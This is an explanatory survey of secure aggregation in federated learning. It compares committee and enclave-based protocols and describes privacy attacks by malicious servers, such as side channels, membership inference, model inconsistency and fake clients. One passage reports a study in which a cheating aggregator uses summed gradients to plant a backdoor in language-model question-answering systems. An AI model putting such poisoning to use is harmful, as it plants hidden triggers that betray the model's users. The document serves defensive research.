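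Having all the data at the start lets Google space out each phone's contributions, so the model needs less noise for the same privacy. In the English comparison at 5,000 rounds, the old system could use the same phone up to eight times, with as few as 561 rounds between uses, while the new one used a phone at most three times, at least 1,822 rounds apart. In a live test with 3.5 million devices per group, people typed as fast with a model from the new system as with the existing model. The new model's privacy loss, by the measure Google uses, was 0.215, compared with 0.641 for the existing model. Training took three weeks instead of two months.

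The rule against answering twice also applies when a training program crashes. If the program publishes a noisy model every ten rounds and fails in round 206, it may restart from the state saved after any of rounds 200 to 205, but not from an earlier state, because it would then publish the model for round 200 again with new noise.

So far Google has trained models of up to 10 million parameters this way, on as few as 14 machines. Daly and colleagues say that much larger models may need enclaves with graphics processors, and that communication between the machines could become a bottleneck.

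The move also makes an enclave breach more damaging. An attacker who broke into an enclave that only adds up updates would have to reconstruct the users' text from them, whereas in the new system the attacker would get the training data itself.

### When the hardware fails

Eichner and colleagues argue that their system protects data as long as either the hardware works as its maker promises or the rest of the platform is uncompromised. An attack therefore needs both a hardware flaw and an operator, or an intruder in the operator's systems, to exploit it. But a single flaw can affect every enclave on the same type of processor. The processor's maker also vouches for every attestation, so a maker acting dishonestly or under a government order could certify an enclave that leaks data.

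Many known weaknesses in secure hardware are side channels, which reveal secrets through a program's behaviour instead of its output. The operator might watch which parts of memory a program uses, how long it runs or how much data it sends. AMD's SEV-SNP, the technology behind Google's first deployments, encrypts memory, but the same data at the same address always has the same encrypted form, so the operator can see when a value changes. An attacker could use such information to recover a decryption key, or the noise that protects a published result.

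AMD and Intel write their own cryptographic code so that its timing and memory use don't depend on secrets, but they leave customers to do the same in their own programs. AMD advises customers to avoid memory access patterns that depend on secret data, because SEV-SNP doesn't hide those patterns from the operator. Programs can hide the patterns by shuffling their data in memory, but this slows the programs considerably. Eichner and colleagues' published design had no such defences in its programs. It also did not cover attacks by people with physical access to the processor, for which Eichner and colleagues knew of no remedy.

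Deadlines are also hard to enforce, because enclaves have no reliable clock. Phones do not upload if the ledger's time is too far off, but after the upload the operator could give the ledger old timestamps and keep the decryption keys usable for longer than promised. The limits on how often programs may use the data would still apply.

Gascón and Raykova wrote in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (May 2026) that researchers regularly find new side channels in enclaves and will probably find more. For statistics about Android's safety features, Google has therefore added a layer of cryptography that keeps each phone's individual data encrypted even inside the enclave.

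## 2023 to 2026: committees and clients that send one message

A SecAgg client exchanges keys, distributes secret shares, uploads its update and later helps remove the masks. Several protocols published since 2023 reduce this to a single upload and leave the rest to a committee, a small group of clients or servers that helps remove the masks from the sum. Those that use the least bandwidth use about as much as SecAgg. But privacy now depends on the committee, and a few dozen colluding members can expose every client's update.

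### Why waiting for other clients became the problem

*Willow* (Bell-Clark, Gascón and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of phones that become available at a rate of ten per second. A server would take almost 17 minutes to gather 10,000 clients, and some of the first would go offline before the last arrived.

With pairwise masks, the server must wait for enough clients to join before it can assign partners, and a client cannot compute its masks until it knows its partners. SecAgg+ gives each client fewer partners but does not shorten this wait. Gascón and Raykova write that Google's earlier protocols saw limited use because phones had to stay online through several rounds of messages.

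A seed helper, like the one in Papaya, removes the wait because each client sends one message whenever it is ready, but the helper then holds every client's seed. Each client could instead split its seed among the members of a committee, but the server would still have to remove the masks. Recovering the seeds one by one would expose every update. Recovering only their sum would not help, because an ordinary pseudorandom generator does not turn the sum of the seeds into the sum of the masks, which is why LightSecAgg could not use seeds.

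### Adding up keys instead of masks

The way out is a generator that turns the sum of the seeds into the sum of the masks. Cryptographers call such masks key-homomorphic, and usually call the seeds keys. Suppose a is a public number and client i has the short secret key k_i and the update x_i. The client sends

$$c_i = a\,k_i + t\,e_i + x_i \pmod q,$$

where e_i is a small random number, or noise, and t is larger than the largest possible sum of updates. Adding the messages gives

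$$\sum_i c_i = a\sum_i k_i + t\sum_i e_i + \sum_i x_i \pmod q.$$

A server that learns the sum of the keys can subtract the first term. It then divides by t and keeps the remainder, which is the sum of the updates.

For example, let a be 37, t be 10 and q be 101:

| Client | Update | Key | 37 × key, modulo 101 | Noise × 10 | Upload, modulo 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 2 | 4 | 47 | 10 | 59 |
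| Bob | 5 | 2 | 74 | −10 | 69 |
| Carol | 1 | 3 | 10 | 20 | 31 |

The uploads add up to 58 modulo 101. The keys add up to 9, and 37 × 9 is 30 modulo 101. Subtracting 30 from 58 leaves 28, and the last digit, 8, is the sum of the updates.

Without the noise, anyone who guessed one number in Alice's update could calculate her key and read the rest. The noise turns finding the key into a problem called learning with errors, which nobody knows how to solve efficiently when keys are long enough. In practice, keys contain one thousand to several thousand numbers. A longer update doesn't require a longer key, because clients can reuse the same key with a new public multiplier for each part of the update.

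In the example round with 10% dropouts, a SecAgg server regenerates about 95,000 full-length masks, while a server using key-homomorphic masks expands only one key. SASH (2022) and ACORN already used such masks, but they summed the keys with pairwise masks, which required the extra message rounds again.

The noise makes messages longer, an effect called ciphertext expansion. Even in the small example, the modulus had to grow from 10 to 101. Willow limits this expansion by packing several numbers into one large number, so that they share the extra bits needed for noise. With 1,000 clients and ten million 16-bit values per update, it packs 16 values of 26 bits each into 429 bits. That leaves 13 bits for noise, less than one bit per value.

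The server also learns the sum of the keys, which SecAgg never reveals. Bell-Clark et al. prove that this doesn't help the server read individual updates if clients draw their keys and noise from slightly wider distributions than the encryption would otherwise need.

### Flamingo and LERNA: one setup for many rounds

*Flamingo* (Ma, Woods and colleagues, 2023) keeps pairwise masks and avoids the wait by fixing the schedule in advance. All clients register public keys before training, and a public source of random numbers determines who takes part in each round. Clients then work out their partners and masks without receiving any messages, so each sends one message per round. A committee of clients, called decryptors, helps the server recover the second masks of the clients that finished and the pairwise masks of those that dropped out.

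The masked numbers are no wider than in SecAgg. But the decryptors have to process something for every client, so their load grows with the number of clients in the round. Colluding and missing decryptors together must make up less than a third of the committee.

Flamingo also requires a large share of the scheduled phones to be online when their round comes. Bell-Clark and colleagues consider this unrealistic for the applications they have in mind. Ma's group left open the question of how to let new clients join during training.

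*LERNA* (2023) uses key-homomorphic masks with a fixed committee. Each client splits a long-lived key among the members once and sends one masked update per round. The members combine their shares for the clients that took part. The setup takes about 2 GB for each client and 4.4 GB for each committee member. The committee has about 16,000 clients, sixteen times as many as take part in the example round, and a majority of them must be honest. A smaller committee is possible, but its members have to do much more work.

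*OPA* (Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou, 2024) compares its protocol with LERNA for 20,000 clients and updates of 50,000 numbers. After the setup, a LERNA client sends 0.91 MB per round and an OPA client sends 2.36 MB. If the numbers have 16 bits, the expansion factors are about 9 and 24. LERNA's smaller messages offset its setup only after the same client has taken part in more than 1,300 rounds. That may suit a group of banks, but a phone takes part in far fewer rounds (at most eight in Google's older method of training its English keyboard model).

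MicroSecAgg reduces the protocol to three message rounds without using a committee, and each client's cost grows only with a power of log N. As in Heli, the server has to find an exponent to read the result, so the method works only when the sums are small.

### OPA: a new committee every round

OPA needs no setup beyond a published key for each committee member. One round works as follows:

1. The server sends clients the model and the names of the committee members.
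2. Each client picks a fresh key, masks its update and splits the key into Shamir shares. It sends the server the masked update and one encrypted share for each member.
3. The server works out which clients' messages arrived in full and forwards their shares to the committee.
4. Each member adds up its shares and sends the server the total. From enough totals, the server recovers the sum of the keys.

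Take the keys 4, 2 and 3 from the earlier example and a committee of three, any two of whom can recover a secret. The clients share their keys modulo 11, using straight lines with slopes 1, 5 and 3:

| Client | Key | Share for member 1 | Share for member 2 | Share for member 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Bob | 2 | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| Carol | 3 | 6 | 9 | 1 |
| Total, modulo 11 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 3 |

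The server computes 2·7 − 5 = 9, the sum of the keys. If Carol had dropped out, the members would have left out her shares, and the server would have recovered 6.

Each committee member sends one message and keeps no data for the next round, so the server can use a new committee every round. Members need to be online only after the clients have finished. Clients don't need to know who else is taking part.

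A malicious server could still try to collect totals both with and without Carol. OPA prevents this in the same way that SecAgg prevents two conflicting lists of survivors, except that honest members answer only once per round instead of signing only once. If m is the size of the committee, t the number of colluding members and r the number of totals needed, then r must satisfy

$$r > \frac{m+t}{2}.$$

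The security theorem also requires that colluding and missing members together make up less than a third of the committee.

The proof of security against a malicious server requires an extra mask for each client. The committee returns the shares of these masks client by client instead of adding them up, so its total work grows with the number of clients.

OPA replaces the random noise with rounding, discarding the last digits of each mask. The rounding errors of 1,024 clients can add up to 1,023, so clients have to leave gaps between the values they send. Mehmood and colleagues tested OPA with 53 bits for each masked number. At that width, a client in the example round would upload 6.9 MB, an expansion factor of about 3.3.

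If the committee had 461 members and each share packed 250 numbers, the shares of the key would add only about 60 kB. They add proportionally more to a shorter update because they don't shrink with it, which probably explains much of the 2.36 MB that OPA needs for 50,000 numbers. A committee member in the example round would receive about 130 kB of shares. With a million clients, a member would receive 32 MB, even if each share packed 1,017 numbers.

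Computation is harder to reduce. To make a mask, a client multiplies its key by a public matrix with 2,048 entries for each number in the update. For the example update, the matrix has about two billion 128-bit entries, which take up 34 GB. Clients can generate it piece by piece, but they still have to process all of it. Mehmood's group left OPA out of a test with 1.1 million parameters because OPA needed too much memory. Willow avoids such a large matrix by using polynomials, which need far fewer random coefficients.

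### Willow: a committee that decrypts one short sum

In OPA, each client sends a separate share to every committee member. A Willow client encrypts its key once, under a public key that belongs to the whole committee:

1. Before collecting any data, the committee members, called decryptors, each create part of a secret key. They publish the matching public key and give one another shares of their parts in case someone drops out.
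2. Each client masks its update with a fresh key, encrypts this key for the committee and sends both to the server. It can do so at any time.
3. The server adds up the masked updates and, separately, the encrypted keys. The encryption allows this addition without decrypting anything.
4. The decryptors jointly decrypt the sum of the keys, and the server uses it to unmask the sum of the updates.

The committee decrypts a single short message, however long the updates are. Each decryptor transfers about 124 kB and computes for a few seconds. In OPA, a committee member's load would be slightly higher in the example round and would grow with the number of clients.

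The decryptors must be online before the clients start and again after the clients finish. Decryption takes two message rounds because the remaining decryptors have to replace the contributions of any that dropped out, which they do by revealing the missing decryptors' parts of the secret key to the server. Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou therefore question how Willow could serve many rounds without repeating the setup. Bell-Clark's group argues that the same committee can use one setup for several sums.

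A client's upload for 16-bit values is:

| Values in the update | Raw update | Upload with Willow | Expansion factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 kB | 53 kB | 27 |
| 100,000 | 200 kB | 494 kB | 2.5 |
| 2^20, example round | 2.1 MB | 3.8 MB | 1.8 |
| 10,000,000 | 20 MB | 38 MB | 1.9 |

The example row is calculated from the published settings for 1,000 clients, and the other rows are measurements. Short updates expand the most because the encrypted key alone takes tens of kilobytes. Bell-Clark and colleagues state in their text that Willow and Flamingo both need about 10 MB for ten million values. This must be a mistake, since the raw values alone take 20 MB and their tables give 34 to 52 MB for Willow, depending on the number of clients.

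In the example round, Willow's upload is slightly larger than SecAgg's total traffic of 3.6 MB, and the client can disconnect as soon as the upload finishes.

In exchange, the server does more computation. It takes 407 milliseconds per client to check a proof that comes with each encrypted key, compared with about 2.5 milliseconds per client in Flamingo and 0.25 in LERNA. For 1,024 clients, that is seven minutes on one processor core. But the server can check each proof as it arrives, and at ten arrivals per second, four or five cores would keep up. Bell-Clark's group estimated that the computation for a million clients would cost less than 50 US cents.

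Making the proof takes a client up to 1.8 seconds. Because the proof concerns only the random key, the client can prepare it before training ends.

### Attacks that isolate one client's key

The proofs prevent an attack by clients who can see what others send to the server. Suppose Alice and Bob have uploaded their encrypted keys, and Dave colludes with the server. Dave adds Alice's and Bob's encrypted keys, reverses the sign and submits the result as his own. When Carol joins, Alice's and Bob's keys cancel against Dave's fake key, so the committee decrypts only Carol's key and the server can read her update.

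To rule this out, each client attaches a zero-knowledge proof that it knows the key it has encrypted. Dave cannot make such a proof, because he doesn't know Alice's and Bob's keys.

A malicious server could cheat by having the committee decrypt a single client's key, or by counting one client's message many times. Willow therefore adds a group called verifiers. The server arranges short fingerprints of all the encrypted keys in a tree, where each parent node contains the sum of its two children. The verifiers check that the clients' proofs are valid, that the sums are correct, and that no client appears twice. They then sign the result, which the decryptors accept only if it has enough signatures.

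The tree contains no private data, so anyone can check it. Verification requires less than 1.5 kB per client, or about 1.5 MB for the whole example round. It takes 407 milliseconds per client, but the server can divide the tree among several groups of verifiers.

Random checks are a cheaper option for a server that has a reputation to lose. If honest verifiers make s checks, each covering w of the n clients, they miss a single false entry with probability

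$$\left(1-\frac{w}{n}\right)^s \le e^{-ws/n}.$$

To catch the server with 90% probability, they have to check about 2.3 times as many entries as there are clients, counting repeats.

With these checks, Willow protects honest clients even if all the other clients collude, as long as the colluders form a minority of the decryptors and of each group of verifiers. But a malicious server can still leave out honest clients and fill the round with fake ones, as it can with a seed helper. Bell-Clark and colleagues suggest adding noise for differential privacy to limit what this attack reveals about the honest clients that remain.

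### WillowFold: checking millions of clients at once

Willow's verifiers have to do more work as the number of clients grows. For eight million clients, they would have to read up to 12 GB of fingerprints and proofs, and checking them all once would take about 38 days on one processor core.

*WillowFold* (Hafezi, Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2026) replaces the tree with a chain of proofs. Each time the server adds contributions to the sum, it proves that the new addition and all earlier ones were correct, so verifiers need to check only the last proof. For eight million clients, that proof is smaller than 60 kB and takes less than a second to check. The server stores a 4-byte number for each client instead of 1.5 kB, which reduces the total from 12 GB to 32 MB.

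Hafezi's group also found a gap in Willow's security argument. Dave's attack shows that colluders may see other clients' proofs before making their own, so a proof must be impossible to adapt to a related key as well as hard to make from scratch. WillowFold uses proofs with this stronger property, known as simulation extractability.

### DisAgg: a committee that adds up the updates

The protocols with key-homomorphic masks keep the committee's load small by sending it only keys. In DisAgg, by Mehmood and colleagues, each client instead uses the Lagrange coding of LightSecAgg to split its whole update into shares, and sends one share to each committee member, called an aggregator. The aggregators add up the shares they receive, and the server decodes the sum of the updates from their totals. Clients need no masks or lattice encryption.

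This saves a lot of computation. With 100,000 clients and 100,000 numbers per update, one training iteration took these times:

| Work | OPA | DisAgg |
|---|---|---|
| Setup | 51.0 s | 14.0 s |
| Computation by a client | 27.8 s | 6.2 s |
| Transfer by a client | 6.9 s | 13.6 s |
| Computation by a committee member | 0.2 s | 18.8 s |
| Transfer by a committee member | 1.2 s | 3.7 s |
| Computation by the server | 211.2 s | 8.9 s |
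| Total | 298.3 s | 65.3 s |

DisAgg was 4.6 times faster overall, and at least three times faster in the main comparisons with 10,000 or more clients and updates of at least 10,000 numbers. Mehmood's group ran the test on one machine, measuring the computing times but calculating the transfer times from the amount of data and from assumed connection speeds.

A client sends more data than with OPA. If there are A aggregators and each share packs ρ numbers, the shares together are A/ρ times as long as the update. With 10,000 clients, 220 aggregators and ρ = 100, a client sends 2.2 field elements of 128 bits for each number in its update. The inputs have 39 bits, so the expansion factor is 7.2. With 16-bit inputs in the same field it would be 17.6, although a smaller field would reduce this.

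Most of the load falls on the aggregators. In that configuration, each downloads about 16 MB for an update that would be only 49 kB without protection. With a million clients and a million numbers per update, the fastest setting requires each aggregator to download 12 GB per iteration, compared with 32 MB for an OPA committee member. Even on the assumed 5G connection of 20 MB per second, the 12 GB download takes ten minutes. The group estimates that a larger committee reduces the download to 269 MB while keeping a threefold speed advantage.

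Slower connections reduce or reverse DisAgg's speed advantage over OPA. When 40% of the simulated clients used 4G, DisAgg was still 10 to 30% faster, but with 40% on 3G, it was 20 to 30% slower. When 10% used 3G, the server could restore DisAgg's lead by excluding those clients, but this left out the data of people with poor connections and lowered accuracy by about 1.5% after 30 iterations. Clients that serve as aggregators also don't contribute an update.

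DisAgg assumes an honest-but-curious server. The protocol still has an initial wait, because the server must receive public keys from a full group of clients before it picks aggregators from among them.

### Hyb-Agg: one message without a committee

*One-Shot Secure Aggregation* (Emmaka and Tran, 2025) describes Hyb-Agg, a committee-free protocol for small connected devices. Each client encrypts its update under its own key and computes the value that would decrypt it. The client hides this value with SecAgg's pairwise masks, then sends the encrypted update and the masked value to the server. When the server adds up the messages, the masks cancel, leaving a combined value that decrypts the sum of the updates.

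With 50 clients and 8,192 numbers per update, a Raspberry Pi, a small low-cost computer, took 0.43 seconds to do each client's work and 0.19 seconds to do the server's. For 65,536 numbers, each client uploads 6.3 MB, whether there are ten clients or 500. Emmaka and Tran give an expansion factor of about 12 relative to 64-bit inputs, rising to 24 for vectors of around 4,000 numbers, because short vectors leave much of the encrypted message empty. Relative to 16-bit inputs, the factors are 48 and 96, and a client in the example round would upload about 100 MB.

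The extra traffic doesn't seem to add any privacy. If the server adds the two parts of one client's message, it gets the update plus the pairwise mask and a little noise. The client could have sent the masked update directly, as in the first step of SecAgg's derivation, for an expansion factor of 1.625. In both cases, only the masks hide the update.

Hyb-Agg shares the weaknesses of that first step. Every client needs the public keys of all the others before it can send its message, and a single dropout makes the sum unusable. Emmaka and Tran suggest adding secret shares of the masks, but this would require extra messages again. Their protocol does protect a client even if the server colludes with all but one of the other clients.

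### What happens when colluders sit on the committee

The next table compares what the protocols require besides the clients' uploads:

| Protocol | Who must be online | Load on each committee member | Collusion tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flamingo | Clients scheduled in advance, decryptors | Grows with the number of clients | Less than a third of the committee, counting missing members |
| LERNA | Clients at any time after setup, a fixed committee | 4.4 GB at setup, plus work in every round | A minority of the committee |
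| OPA | Clients at any time in the round, committee at the end | 130 kB for 1,024 clients, 32 MB for a million | Less than a third of the committee, counting missing members |
| Willow | Clients at any time, committee before and after | 124 kB, plus checking proofs | A minority of decryptors and of verifiers |
| DisAgg | A group gathered in advance, aggregators | 16 MB for 10,000 clients and values | A chosen fraction of clients, if the server is honest-but-curious |
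| Hyb-Agg | Every client | No committee | All but two clients |

Bell-Clark et al. tested with 100 decryptors. If any 50 of them can decrypt, 50 colluders, equal to about 5% of the clients in the example round, can unmask every client. SecAgg withstands any 512 colluding clients.

A random draw makes such a concentration of colluders unlikely only if most clients are honest. If 18% of a large population colludes, the chance that at least 50 of 100 randomly chosen members collude is below one in a trillion. If a third collude, the chance is about one in 2,400. In the example round, where half may collude, it is more than one in two. A committee drawn from those clients cannot provide the protection the example requires, so the members would have to come from a more trustworthy group.

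The risk also depends on how often the committee changes. If a third of the clients collude, a fixed committee has the same one-in-2,400 chance of being corrupt, but a corrupt one could expose every round of training. With a new committee in each of 1,500 rounds, there is almost an even chance that at least one is corrupt, though each corrupt committee could expose only its own round. Frequent changes also leave an attacker less time to find and bribe the members.

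The server must not control how the committee is drawn. Flamingo and OPA use a public source of random numbers that no single party can influence, and DisAgg recommends the same if the server might be malicious. Willow assumes that most decryptors are honest and doesn't prescribe a way to choose them. Even a fair draw fails if the server can enter thousands of fake phones, so somebody has to check the candidates' identities. In Willow, only committee members need registered keys, which is easier to arrange than registering every client.

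### Google's combination for Android

Google combined a committee with enclaves in a system it announced on 27 May 2026. Gascón and Raykova, who also worked on Willow, describe a structure similar to Willow's. Each phone sends one message, encrypted with a lattice-based method that lets the server add up the data and the keys without decrypting either. Small committees of phones hold the information needed to decrypt the total, which includes noise for differential privacy. Phones serve on a committee only occasionally, depending on their availability.

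The server's part runs inside an attested enclave, which handles only encrypted contributions and the noisy total. Bell-Clark and colleagues had already proposed using an enclave as Willow's verifier. Side channels do no harm in that role because the verifier receives no private data.

Google plans to use the system for SafetyCore, an Android service that helps apps detect unwanted content on the phone. Its developers want to know how often the detectors are right without seeing the content that triggered them. Such statistics are usually much shorter than model updates, so a high expansion factor matters less. The announcement gives no figures for traffic, committee size or noise, but with Willow's published settings, a phone reporting 1,000 16-bit counters would upload 53 kB.

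## What the sums still reveal

Even a perfect secure aggregation protocol gives the server a sum, which contains some information about every client included in it. Smaller groups reduce SecAgg's overhead but reveal more about each client. A malicious server can extract far more by choosing who takes part or which model each client receives.

### Small groups hide less

Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol each hold a random digit from 0 to 9, and the server learns that their digits add up to 8. This rules out a 9 for all three. Of the 45 combinations that add up to 8, nine give Alice a 0 and only one gives her an 8. The chance that she holds a 0 therefore rises from 10% to 20%, and the chance that she holds an 8 falls from 10% to about 2%.

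If a thousand clients each hold a random digit, the sum typically differs from 4,500 by about 90. Any one client's digit can change the sum by at most 9, so the server learns almost nothing about that digit. On average, the sum of three digits reveals about 0.3 of the 3.3 bits of information in each digit, while the sum of a thousand reveals about 0.0007 bits.

Elkordy, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?*, proved a similar result for model updates. They measured leakage as mutual information, the number of bits by which the sum reduces the server's uncertainty about one client's update. If N clients each train on a batch of B examples, the leakage in one round is at most

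$$\frac{C\,d^*}{(N-1)B}+\frac{d^*}{2}\log\frac{N}{N-1}.$$

d* is the number of independent directions in which updates vary, and C is a constant that depends on how the gradients are distributed. Both terms shrink roughly in proportion to 1/N. Because d* can be much smaller than the number of parameters, leakage doesn't necessarily grow in proportion to model size.

Only honest clients that finish the round count towards N. If half of the clients in the example round collude and 10% drop out, 461 honest clients remain, and the bound is about 2.2 times as high as it would be with all 1,024.

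Dividing a round into groups, as Google did in 2019, therefore trades privacy for traffic. The table applies the SecAgg formula and this bound to the example round, without colluders or dropouts:

| Clients per group | Expansion factor | Leakage bound, relative to one group of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1.73 | 1 |
| 256 | 1.53 | 4 |
| 32 | 1.32 | 33 |
| 8 | 1.19 | About 140 |

Elkordy and colleagues also estimated the leakage in simulations with up to 50 clients and networks of 7,850 to about 90,000 parameters. With more than 20 clients, the sum contained less than 5% of the information in a client's batch of CIFAR-10 photographs, and less than 2% for MNIST digits. This is less safe than it sounds, because a batch held 32 images, and 5% of its information is as much as 1.6 whole images contain.

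Leakage also adds up over rounds, so training methods that need fewer rounds can reduce both traffic and leakage. In training to 85% accuracy on MNIST, clients that used all their data in each round leaked 0.058% of it in total, while clients that used one batch per round needed more rounds and leaked 0.11%.

The bound gives no numerical guarantee, because C is unknown for real models. The proof also assumes that all clients draw their data from the same distribution, and its assumptions about gradients exclude many common neural networks. Mutual information is also an average, so it can miss rare cases. For example, if only one person in a round typed "tonight", the sum's embedding row for that word is exactly that person's row, whether the round has three clients or a thousand, although the sum doesn't identify that person.

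### Telling two updates apart

A server may need little information to answer a simple question about a client. *Secure Aggregation is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks* (Ngo, Östman and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a server that knows two possible updates can tell from the sum which one a client sent. The server treats the other clients' updates as noise. It simulates training to estimate how that noise behaves, then checks which of the two updates fits the sum better.

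With many clients, the noise roughly follows a bell curve. The distance between the two candidates, measured in units of the noise, then determines how often the server is wrong. If n other clients take part and all updates obey the same limit on their length, the distance for the worst pair of candidates is

$$\Delta \ge 2\sqrt{d/n}.$$

If the server makes both kinds of error equally often, it is wrong with probability Φ(−Δ/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the example round, Δ is at least 64, so the server would almost never be wrong. Lowering Δ to 1 would take at least four million clients for a model with 2^20 parameters, and the server would still guess correctly 69% of the time.

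In the experiments, 60, 70 or 90 out of 100 clients took part in a single round. One model had 210 parameters and used census records, and the other had 7,850 and classified handwritten digits. For the smaller model, both error rates could be as low as 0.5% at the same time, and they were lower for the larger one. Increasing the number of clients from 60 to 90 made little difference.

These figures describe a bad case for the client. Ngo and colleagues searched thousands of simulated updates for the pair that was easiest to tell apart, and their server could draw 25,000 sample updates from the same population. A real server trying to reconstruct an unknown photograph has a much harder task. The results are compatible with those of Elkordy's group, because choosing between two known updates takes only one bit of information, while 5% of the information in a batch of CIFAR-10 images is more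 than 2,000 bits.

*Differentially Private Federated Learning without Noise Addition* (2024) examines when other clients' updates can provide differential privacy without added noise. The guarantee depends on the direction in which the summed update varies least. If only one client types a word, the others' updates don't vary in that word's row and cannot hide that client's contribution to it. Secure aggregation thus gives strictly weaker confidentiality than differential privacy, as *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2023) points out, but it doesn't make the model less accurate.

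### Tests on newer models

Many institutions now fine-tune large pretrained models with LoRA, which freezes the original model and trains a small set of added parameters. This makes updates much shorter and gives an attacker less information.

*Breaking the Privacy Promise* (Badiya, Manna and colleagues, 2026) showed that images can still leak from image classifiers fine-tuned this way. In the attack, the server has all clients train extra parameters that record where each part of an image belongs. It then uses an image generator to search for pictures that would produce the same gradients. Most of the tests were on individual updates, but the attack also recovered meaningful information from sums over four clients who each trained on one or four images. Every client receives the same model, so comparing models would not expose the attack.

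*When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) tested question-answering systems based on large language models. The server could extract enough about the clients' data from summed gradients to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen input triggers. The paper focuses on training among institutions, where groups are small. Neither study shows how much a large model's updates would leak in a sum over a thousand phones.

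### Comparing sums from different rounds

A second server or enclave may answer only once per round, because two sums that differ by one client reveal that client's update. Sums from different rounds can cause the same problem.

Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol hold 2, 5 and 1 in every round, but only two of them take part each time. Over three rounds, the server learns that Alice and Bob have 7 together, Bob and Carol 6, and Alice and Carol 3. Adding the three sums counts everyone twice, so the total for all three people is 16/2 = 8. Subtracting Bob and Carol's 6 leaves 2, which is Alice's number.

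*Securing Secure Aggregation* (So et al., 2021) proves that selecting clients at random each round almost certainly lets the server recover every client's individual model from the sums after about as many rounds as there are clients. The proof assumes that each client's trained model stays the same from round to round and that each round includes a fixed fraction of the clients.

They also tested the attack on models that changed slightly. With 40 clients, eight per round, the server used 40 rounds late in training to estimate every client's model. The average squared error was 0.17% of the model's squared length. This may overstate the attack's success, because by then all the clients' models were probably very similar. Using the shared model as the estimate for every client might also have given a low error, without revealing anything about the small differences that contain private data.

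Gilbert doubts that the attack matters much, because it needs updates that have almost stopped changing, while reconstructing data from updates worked best early in training, when updates are large. Large populations also make the attack harder. In Google's English keyboard training, each phone took part at most eight times, so the server would never collect enough sums to work out the individual updates of millions of phones. A few dozen institutions that train together for hundreds of rounds are more exposed, especially if different ones drop out each round.

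To prevent the attack, So and colleagues divide clients into fixed batches whose members always take part together or not at all. For example, if eight clients form four batches of two, the server can pick any two batches for a round with four clients. However the server combines the sums, it can never separate the updates of clients in the same batch.

The rule adds nothing to a client's traffic in a round, but one unavailable client keeps its whole batch out. If each client is unavailable 10% of the time, a batch of six is complete only 53% of the time. If there aren't enough complete batches, the server has to skip the round. The table shows test accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 120 clients, 12 per round, when 10% to 50% of clients were unavailable:

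| Selection rule | Fewest clients the server can isolate | Accuracy, similar data | Accuracy, different data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1 | 64.6% | 45.2% |
| Batches of three | 3 | 64.8% | 47.2% |
| Batches of six | 6 | 65.0% | 46.4% |
| Ten fixed groups of 12 | 12 | 55.7% | 37.7% |

Selecting clients in batches of three or six did not reduce accuracy. When clients held different data, these batches gave higher accuracy than random selection, partly because the server favoured clients that had taken part least often. Fixed groups of 12 were so often incomplete that the model learned much less.

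A batch of six still lets the server obtain a sum over only six clients, which hides each of them far less well than a sum over a thousand. If five of them collude, the sixth has no protection. The rule also assumes that every selected client finishes the round. If one fails, the server must leave out the rest of its batch as well, or the sum will include only part of the batch.

### Different models for different clients

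Secure aggregation protects clients' updates, but the server influences those updates through the model it sends. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) showed that a malicious server can use this influence to single out one client.

A malicious server can send Alice the normal model and send everyone else an altered one that produces an update of zero, whatever data they have. If Alice's update is 2, the sum is 2 + 0 + 0, so the server learns her update. The attack works with any number of other clients, even if the aggregation protocol is flawless. Proofs of security against malicious servers don't rule it out, because they assume the adversary cannot change honest clients' inputs.

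Clients can easily notice an all-zero update and refuse to submit it. But Pasquini and colleagues also built a version of the attack that affects as few as two parameters, which clients cannot reliably detect because honest updates contain many zeros too. This version tests whether a particular image is in Alice's batch. On three image datasets, it was about 99% accurate for batches of up to 128 images and never fell below 96%.

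*MineGrad* (2026) used inconsistent models to recover text from language models fine-tuned with LoRA under secure aggregation. The attack failed when clients clipped their gradients, scaling them down to a maximum length of 1. Differentially private training already includes clipping, but this result does not show that clipping would stop other attacks.

A more general defence is to check that all clients have the same model. Each client can sign a hash of the model it received, and the others check the signature against their own hash. With 64-byte signatures, a client in the example round would download about 65 kB. The check takes an extra message round unless clients combine it with the setup.

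Pasquini's group also proposed a method that needs no extra messages. Each pair of clients derives its mask from both the shared seed and the model. If Alice and Bob have the same model, they both get the mask 7, and it cancels in the sum. If Bob has a different model, he might get 3 instead, and the server gets a meaningless sum.

Both methods require clients to know one another's genuine public keys. They also conflict with asynchronous training, where clients are meant to have different versions of the model, and Pasquini's group left that case as an open problem. Neither method stops a server from sending the same harmful model to everyone. The 2025 survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* still recommends checking that models are consistent.

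### Fake clients and the need for a trusted third party

A server can also isolate Alice's update by filling the rest of the round with fake clients, whose updates it knows and can subtract from the sum. *Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning* (2023) notes that users cannot check whether the other participants are real.

Gilbert argues that without a trusted third party, no secure aggregation protocol can withstand a malicious server. The server chooses the participants and relays all their messages, so everyone Alice communicates with may be fake. If they are, the only real parties are Alice and the server. If the server contributes 6 and the sum is 8, Alice must have contributed 2. No encryption can prevent this, because the server can work out her number from the sum.

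This argument is correct under its assumptions, but they exclude protocols already claimed to be secure against malicious servers. The 2017 version of SecAgg relies on a directory of registered public keys and limits the number of colluding clients, including fake ones. The 2025 protocol *Setup Once, Secure Always* similarly requires minimum numbers of honest clients and intermediate servers. Gilbert counts a key directory as a trusted third party, so the lemma does not contradict these protocols' proofs.

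Gilbert argues that even a trusted third party would not be enough. The server decides which clients count as dropouts, so it could exclude honest clients until its fake ones are in the majority, then use the fake clients' shares to unmask the remaining honest clients.

SecAgg's thresholds prevent this as long as the number of fake clients stays within the assumed limit. In the example round with 512 colluders, 769 clients must finish, so the sum includes at least 257 honest clients. If the server excludes the other 255 honest clients, its accomplices make up about two-thirds of those remaining, but they still hold only 512 of the 769 shares they need.

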